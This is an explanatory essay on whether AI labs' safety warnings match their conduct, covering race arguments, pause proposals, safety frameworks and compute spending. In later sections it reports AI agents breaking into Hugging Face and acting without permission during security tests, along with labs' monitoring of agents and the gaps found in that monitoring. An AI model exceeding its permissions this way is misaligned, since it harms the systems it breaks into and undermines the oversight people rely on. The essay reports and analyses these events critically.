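On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman called for limits on superintelligence to keep people in control of the future. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compared this to a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke sums up a common charge against the heads of the labs, that they would stop building if they believed their own warnings.

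Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent and Musk has put his p(doom) at around 20 percent. An airline boss who sold tickets while saying the plane had a one-in-ten chance of crashing would seem either dishonest or monstrous. Critics conclude that the lab chiefs either don't believe their own numbers or don't care about the people at risk.

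Closing one AI lab does not make its owner or anyone else safe from an AI catastrophe if the other labs carry on. A person can therefore believe that AI threatens human survival and keep building it without contradiction, provided that stopping would not reduce the danger.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later in a lawsuit between them, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first.

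Amodei makes a fuller case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all, and deciding that the size of the danger depends on how people build it. He founded Anthropic to start what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and tries to attract staff by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to match it. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this. He believes the overall risk from AI is lower with a company run this way than without it.

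He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He also admits a "real tension", because a company can do more to make others improve when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei's other reasons for building AI would apply even if Anthropic had no influence on its rivals. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and that refusing to build AI would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic likewise argues in a policy paper on competition with China that democracies must lead in developing AI.

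OpenAI's chief scientist sounds less comfortable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that around 2017 the company decided it needed far more computing power to stay at the frontier and influence what happened there. He now gives the same reason for working towards recursive self-improvement. Yet he also writes that he isn't claiming researchers should collectively speed up the field greatly. Economists would call this a collective action problem, because each lab does what it thinks it must to keep up, and together they produce a pace that even some of their leaders would not choose.

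Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, but he calls racing ahead regardless of the consequences "absurd". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI published his essay alongside a post about how much its AI agents were speeding up research. OpenAI reported in the post that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

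In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI.

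### When joining the race lowers the risk

The defence can be turned into a condition with four quantities. Let r_o be the risk of catastrophe if the careful lab stays out and others build the technology. Let r_u be the risk if the careful lab takes part and leads, and w the chance that it does lead. Finally, let a be the risk that its participation adds by making everyone go faster. If the lab stays out, the risk is r_o. If it takes part, the risk is

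w × r_u + (1 − w) × r_o + a.

Taking part is therefore safer only if w × (r_o − r_u) is greater than a. The lab's chance of leading, multiplied by the extra safety it would bring if it led, has to exceed the danger it adds by racing.

Suppose the lab has a 30 percent chance of leading, and the risk of extinction is 15 percent if it leads and 20 percent if others do. Before counting the effect of a faster race, the lab's participation lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points, from 20 to 18.5 percent. If the faster race adds 1 point, the lab still makes the world slightly safer. If it adds 2 points, the lab makes the world less safe, even though it is more careful than its rivals and everyone who works there means well.

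The table shows how much added risk the defence could tolerate under other assumptions. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | w | r_o | r_u | Largest tolerable a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 20% | 15% | 1.5 points |
| The careful lab almost removes the danger | 0.3 | 20% | 2% | 5.4 points |
| The careful lab is hardly safer than the rest | 0.3 | 20% | 19% | 0.3 points |
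| The careful lab is unlikely to lead | 0.1 | 20% | 15% | 0.5 points |

Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which would put him near the second row. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the labs closely, is nearer the third. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to race to the top, and that this leads others to run both races too. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the second race doesn't justify the first. The two men may agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast the race is going, but disagree about whether Anthropic should take part in it because they disagree about how much safer Anthropic would make it.

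The condition is slightly unfair to Amodei because it credits a careful lab only when that lab leads, while his race to the top is supposed to improve the other labs too. If Anthropic's example reduced the risk by 1 point whenever another lab led, the gain in the first row would rise by 0.7 points, to 2.2. This effect would help the defence, but Amodei's evidence for it is mostly what he has seen in recruiting. A rival that copies a popular safety practice to attract job candidates may copy the least demanding version.

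### What the calculation leaves out

A lab can improve its chance of leading by spending less time on testing, but this makes its lead less valuable. If the lab in the example raised w from 0.3 to 0.5 this way, and r_u rose from 15 to 18 percent, the gain from its taking part would fall from 1.5 points to 1, even though it would be more likely to win. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each gain speed by skimping on safety. It finds that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that letting teams know more about one another's progress can too.

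*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This helps the defence in one way, because Anthropic's absence would change little if rivals would reach the same point a few months later. But it also means that the leader can spend only a few extra months on safety before a rival overtakes it. Unless those months are unusually productive, r_u cannot be far below r_o.

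Every lab can also make the same calculation. Suppose three labs each consider joining a race in which the risk is 20 percent. Each believes it has a 30 percent chance of leading and would cut the risk to 15 percent if it did. Each would also add 1 percentage point of risk by making the race faster. Each therefore expects to reduce the risk by half a point, so all three join and together add 3 points. If all three are as careful as they believe, the total risk falls to 18.5 percent. If one is wrong and is no safer than the rest of the field, the risk stays at 20 percent. If two are wrong, it rises to 21.5 percent, even though no lab lied or was reckless on purpose.

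People worried about AI have founded three competing companies, which can't all be the only careful one. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes how Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and have since presented their company as the more responsible one. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause for six months, and founded a new AI company the same year. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic of racing to superintelligence because it thought itself the only responsible lab.

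The people who run labs are also not a fair sample of those who considered the argument. Bostrom and two colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups independently consider starting a lab, a new lab would in fact make the world more dangerous, and each group has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly thinking the opposite, then the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Because people who find the argument unconvincing rarely become lab chiefs, the fact that nearly every lab chief accepts it is weak evidence that it is right.

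### Money and honest mistakes

A company acting on this defence would do the same things as one acting out of greed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf cites reports that it expected to tell investors about a potential $30 trillion market. He writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. It went ahead in November, less than two weeks before Part 2 appeared.

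The share sale by itself is weak evidence of either sincerity or cynicism. If a careful lab has to stay near the front to do any good, it needs enormous sums for computing power, and selling shares is an obvious way to raise them. A cynic who only wanted to be rich would also have sold shares. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that OpenAI had put off its own listing that year and said it was continuing its safety efforts. This is slightly better evidence of sincerity, although companies also delay listings for financial reasons.

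People can honestly reach a conclusion that profits them. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist injured in a road accident was claiming $100,000. The students predicted what a judge would award, and the researchers paid them a bonus for getting close. Among students who learned which side they were on before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. Among those who learned it only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. Knowing their side in advance seems to have changed how the students read the file.

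Lab leaders have considered AI safety from one side for years, with far more at stake than a student's bonus. They have not convinced themselves that AI is harmless, though that would have been the simplest conclusion for them. But r_u, w and a are all guesses, and small biases in them can add up. A founder who thinks the company is a bit safer than it is, a bit more likely to lead and a bit less responsible for speeding up its rivals can sincerely mistake a net harm for a net benefit. Amodei is aware of the general problem. Quartz notes that in a January 2026 essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

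The defence might still be right, so an outsider can't correct for the bias by assuming the opposite. The sensible response is to give little weight to a lab's estimate of its own carefulness and more to evidence that others can check. Some of that evidence, such as the break-ins by Claude models, is unflattering.

### Slowing down together

If racing causes part of the danger, the labs could try to agree to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, points out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A shared slowdown would reduce the danger from racing without changing any lab's chance of leading, and the extra time might make every lab safer. People who disagree about which company is careful could all support it.

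Amodei called for a pause on 12 September 2026. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

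Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help with some of this, because agreements between competitors to limit output can break antitrust law. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. ABC News reports that Amodei thought the easiest of these agreements to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be among the hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

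Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but eleven weeks after the essay there was still no new law.

Part 2 of Amodei's essay proposes rules for large developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to independent audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could block training or a release. In the meantime, Lotz reports, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

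Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is adopting alone. That fits the race defence, since a company that waits loses ground only if its competitors don't wait too. The difference also gives some idea of how little caution a leading lab thinks it can exercise without a law.

Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture, this time citing the fixed costs the plan would impose on businesses that make many small custom models. VandeHei and Allen replied that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection is strong if the rules apply to everyone but much weaker if they apply only to frontier companies, since a start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals would not be using it to build the next frontier model.

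Karpf, by contrast, thinks the plan trusts the industry too much. Bank supervisors can do their job because the law places them in the banks and regulators can impose heavy fines. He suggests that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic will either earn about as much as the staff, paid by people with a stake in the company, or earn a fifth as much and eventually apply for a job there. He wrote this in September, before Amodei proposed making evaluators compulsory. That proposal addresses part of the objection, but an evaluator with a legal right of entry may still hope to be hired.

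Yudkowsky and Soares want the labs to stop altogether. They think r_u is almost as high as r_o, so it hardly matters who leads or whether the race is a little slower. Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". The claim that it is infeasible is in tension with his own plan, because inspectors who could verify a speed limit on self-improving AI inside Chinese data centres could probably also verify a halt, which would be simpler to check. A halt would be harder to negotiate, because each side would have to give up more, and Amodei argues that a country would lose relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". But most of the disagreement is about whether a halt would be desirable, and that depends on whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Both camps need a way to check compliance, and IFP, a think tank, recommends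 that the US government use its talks with China on AI to start preparing one.

### What a promise to slow down is worth

Several of these statements are conditional promises, and a lab that meant to keep racing could make most of them. Such a lab would benefit if its rivals slowed down, so it has a strong reason to say "we will if you will". The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about agreements in general in 1990, arguing that a promise to cooperate is weak evidence of a person's intentions if they would benefit from the other side's cooperation whatever they planned to do themselves.

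The promise also costs little if nobody expects the condition to be met. Suppose slowing down would cost a lab $10 billion, and the lab sees a 5 percent chance that rivals and governments will agree to it. The expected cost of the promise is then $500 million, even if the lab would keep its word. A company might pay that for a better reputation. If the chance of an agreement rose to 60 percent, the expected cost would be $6 billion, and an insincere lab would start looking for objections. In September 2026, President Trump was dismissing calls for a slowdown, so a lab could support one at almost no expected cost. By the end of November, the midterm elections had changed the balance of power in Washington, so asking for a binding law was somewhat riskier and therefore better evidence of sincerity.

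Other promises depend on what the lab itself believes. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". OpenAI has similarly said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. These statements have some value, because employees and journalists can quote them later. But the people judging whether AI can be built safely are those with the most money at stake, and outsiders can't see when they have concluded that it can't. The promises would mean more if the companies said in advance which results would change their minds. The labs' safety frameworks are supposed to do this, and there is a public record of whether the companies have kept to them.

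Anthropic's delay is better evidence than any of these promises because it doesn't depend on anyone else. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and if he is right, the delay was a large sacrifice to make just for show. Outsiders can't easily check the original schedule, though, and stronger security also protects the company's most valuable property. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A six-week delay would offset only a small part of that increase.

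Altman's version is even harder to test. He said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast it otherwise could be, so almost any speed would be consistent with the promise. He did give up one excuse for inaction by saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, though he welcomed federal safety standards.

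## Do the labs' resources and decisions match their warnings?

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, losing time in a close race. Both have also loosened their public promises about when they would stop. Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published how much of its computing power goes to safety, and in one week in July, that was about 6 percent of what it used for research. This record is consistent with people who believe their warnings but rarely put them ahead of keeping up with competitors.

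### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. The company admitted that it had no way to steer a superintelligence, and it promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

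If OpenAI had kept this promise, it would have been good evidence that the company took its own warnings seriously, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't train a product at the same time. The blog post *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* expressed doubt that the team's plan would work but called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower".

The team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it got far less in the company's quarterly budgets and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and did not come back to work after Altman returned, so the team had nobody senior enough to win arguments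 over chips. One source thought the shortage had begun before that. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members.

Part of the trouble was that OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20 percent, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. Even 20 percent every year would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's computing power, because the promise covered only a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing has been tripling each year. If its computing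 power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 supply would have been under 7 percent of the total a year later and under 1 percent by July 2026.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1 or 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The team would have received roughly the same amount if OpenAI had planned to deliver nearly everything in the fourth year, so the company could have claimed to be on schedule until it disbanded the team. Anyone offered a similar promise would need to know what total the percentage refers to and when it is due.

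OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted to put more weight on testing the models they were developing, and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. A company can reasonably change its mind about which research will help, but if the work moved to other teams, the promised chips could have moved with it. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything showing that they did.

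### What the labs spend on safety now

Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent. Anthropic released the safety figure on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wants the public to be able to follow how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes.

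Six percent may still be a lot of money. You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The split between research and serving customers is unclear, but if half went to research, 6 percent of that would be around $300 million for safety in three months. The share still looks small for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2024 paper in Science, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

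Anthropic replies that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's total effort, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This is plausible, since someone studying how a model reasons may need a few chips and several months, while a training run can use tens of thousands of chips. Staff numbers would be a fairer measure, but no frontier lab seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff. Only scattered figures are available, such as the 25 people in Superalignment, or the roughly 150 product engineers whom Anthropic began moving to security work in April 2026.

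Anthropic also chose the week and decided which work counted as safety. Some work is hard to classify, because research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or agreements that limit AI progress. They assume companies would relabel their work to escape such a limit, so they would rather count some harmless research as capability work than let useful capability work pass as safety. Under a rule like theirs, Anthropic's 6 percent could well be lower.

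The same release gives rare detail on how a lab divides oversight between people and machines. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Each week another system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work for closer review, and human reviewers see about 50 of them. Fifty may be enough if the automated filter is good at finding the worst cases. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check this kind of oversight from inside the company.

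OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable share. In August 2026, however, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. This figure resembles the one OpenAI promised in 2023, but it is a share of a smaller quantity, because much of OpenAI's work falls outside the system. It is still better evidence than the promise, because OpenAI requires the monitoring for certain kinds of training. A team that skips it is breaking a rule, whereas the executives who turned down Superalignment's requests were not.

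The share of a lab's publications that concern safety is easier to measure than the share of its chips used for safety work. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles which ones concerned safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It had been falling steadily at Anthropic, and the blogger concluded that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023.

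The count is grounds for little more than a suspicion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so two or three more could change a year's result. A company blog also contains whatever the company wants customers to see, and Anthropic had far more products to announce in 2025 than in 2022. The blogger acknowledges that safety research may have kept its share of Anthropic's work while the rest of the company posted more, and considers Google DeepMind's index of papers a better guide to how researchers spend their time than the other two companies' blogs.

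### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of danger and listed the safeguards each level required. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

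The second version, in October 2024, kept that commitment but loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic had to run its full set of tests every six months instead of every three, and no longer had to leave a fixed margin between the models it tested and the next level of danger. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each level before reaching the one below. That May, eight days before releasing the first model to which it applied its stronger security standard, it decided that the standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

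Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes, some of them good. For example, it had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. It also made additions, such as a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In 2024 it listed its own lapses, including a round of tests it finished three days late, which a company that wanted only to look good would probably not have mentioned.

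The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of what happens elsewhere from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the stricter industry-wide list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One executive told Time that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also mentioned the lack of effective regulation.

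This is the race defence written into company policy, and it depends on a distinction between absolute and marginal risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent whether or not Anthropic trains its next model, because a rival will train a similar one anyway. The absolute risk is 20 percent, but the marginal risk, the amount Anthropic adds, is zero. The old policy would have required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level before going on. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead on the basis that it adds no risk, though it must explain its decision.

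An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. The first two promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, and the last row follows from the rest of the policy:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
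| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No delay; Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a published report, and its board and an independent trust must approve |

The last row is the situation that most worries people who fear a race, and it is probably the most likely. The American labs are so close together, by Amodei's account, that Anthropic will rarely be clearly ahead. The second promise applies only if every close competitor is careful, so one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it.

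The definition of "highly capable" also matters. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second test is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but something else slows it down by as much, because the overall pace then stays the same. The outside group that found Anthropic's pace had doubled may have measured something different, but Anthropic could soon have to decide whether a model qualifies, since the policy leaves that judgment to the company.

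The timing of the February rewrite invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in the policy's change log that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. The evaluation group METR then reviewed Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic had therefore based its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace junior researchers mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

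Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy no longer requires any steps before a release and that Anthropic no longer has to stay physically able to pause. He worries that a company that has not prepared for a pause will not even consider one. In April Anthropic added a line confirming that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, but this did not oblige it to do anything.

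Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, defends the policy's rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that more than a dozen times, often to show that the policy was a firm commitment, unlike vaguer assurances about not pushing AI forward. If so, the promise had helped Anthropic's reputation for over two years, and the company withdrew it before having to give up much to keep it.

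Anthropic has a reasonable defence. A company that no longer believes it would keep a promise should say so, and Anthropic said so publicly and gave its reasons. It also took on new duties to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade itself on them. METR could find the weakness in the survey of 16 people because Anthropic had published its reasoning and asked for a review. Outsiders can now learn more about what Anthropic is doing, although it is harder for them to predict when it would stop.

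### OpenAI's framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The first version allowed the company to keep developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was no worse than "high". OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements".

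To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. The announcement is the most valuable condition because outsiders can check it, while the others depend on OpenAI's own judgment. OpenAI does not appear to have made such an announcement so far. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was also relying more on automated tests to release products faster.

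*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new framework as more sensibly structured than the old one, and welcomes its coverage of the risk of a misaligned model being used inside the company. But the critique complains that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The most severe level of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had its first real test in August 2026. If a model has "Critical" abilities, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The company tightened security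 around Astra, began to monitor all use of the model with tools, and left many other research jobs paused until they met the new standard.

About a month later, Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had released to the public. The release may have been consistent with the framework, since the company had by then put new safeguards in place. But OpenAI had written the rule, decided whether Astra might fall under it and judged when the safeguards were sufficient. It had also announced, while the matter was still open, that it would revise the framework. A company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance may still be acting safely, but outsiders can't learn much from its compliance record.

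### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, publishes the best-known attempt to grade the labs. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the index combines 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI had 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI (founded by Musk), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed.

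According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems reached certain danger levels, and called this "moving the goalposts". The institute advised Anthropic to reverse its change. The institute's summary of the index also notes that the same four companies once banned military uses of their models and now seek defence work. Anthropic may have dropped its ban, but it lost the Pentagon's favour this year by insisting on some safeguards.

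Companies have done worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than people. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in that area in the December 2025 edition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the magazine that the reviewers found it "jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, also wrote in September 2026 that his company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

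The overall grades should be read with some caution. The reviewers for the 2025 edition, a panel of academics and governance specialists, relied on public material and a questionnaire that only five of the eight companies answered. A company that does good work in private will therefore score badly, and one that writes good policies may score better than it deserves. eWeek points out that the grades do not certify any particular model as safe. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, so it has little reason to be generous. These limitations do not account for the Ds and Fs, because a company with a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence would have strong reasons to publish it.

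A lab chief's warnings are also a poor predictor of the company's record in the ranking. Musk puts his p(doom) at around 20 percent, but his company received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta replaced it in fourth, although Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then let jobs resume one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a larger slowdown. For two weeks, the company halted reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning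 run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and paid products continued during the pause. While announcing a mathematical breakthrough, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) presents this and the pause as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to balance safety against winning customers. OpenAI may still have kept its word when it started on the stronger model ten days later, because the pause applied to reinforcement learning and a new model normally spends its first months learning from text.

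Anthropic's statements are harder to reconcile. Constantin (2026) reported on 19 August, in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models acted without permission during security tests. Either the pause began around the time of the first statement, or Anthropic meant something narrower by "slowing down".

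*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look more safety-conscious without slowing so much that they lose customers. If so, this is roughly the race to the top that Amodei hoped for, though it started only after several break-ins. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, suggested that the companies should act "proactively" next time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

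These pauses are some of the best evidence that the labs act on their concerns, because neither company had promised them in advance and both lost time. But a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same. Airlines ground planes after an accident, and OpenAI was facing investigators, a damaged reputation and the possibility of another breach. OpenAI's decision about its largest run is more informative because it was partly a response to test results from Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI held back a valuable project partly because of what a model might do, which is closer to what we would expect from a company worried about a future catastrophe.

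METR later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI widened the monitoring.

Both companies have also withheld models from release. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many staff at the two companies now think their strongest unreleased models are too dangerous to put on the market. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train them at all.

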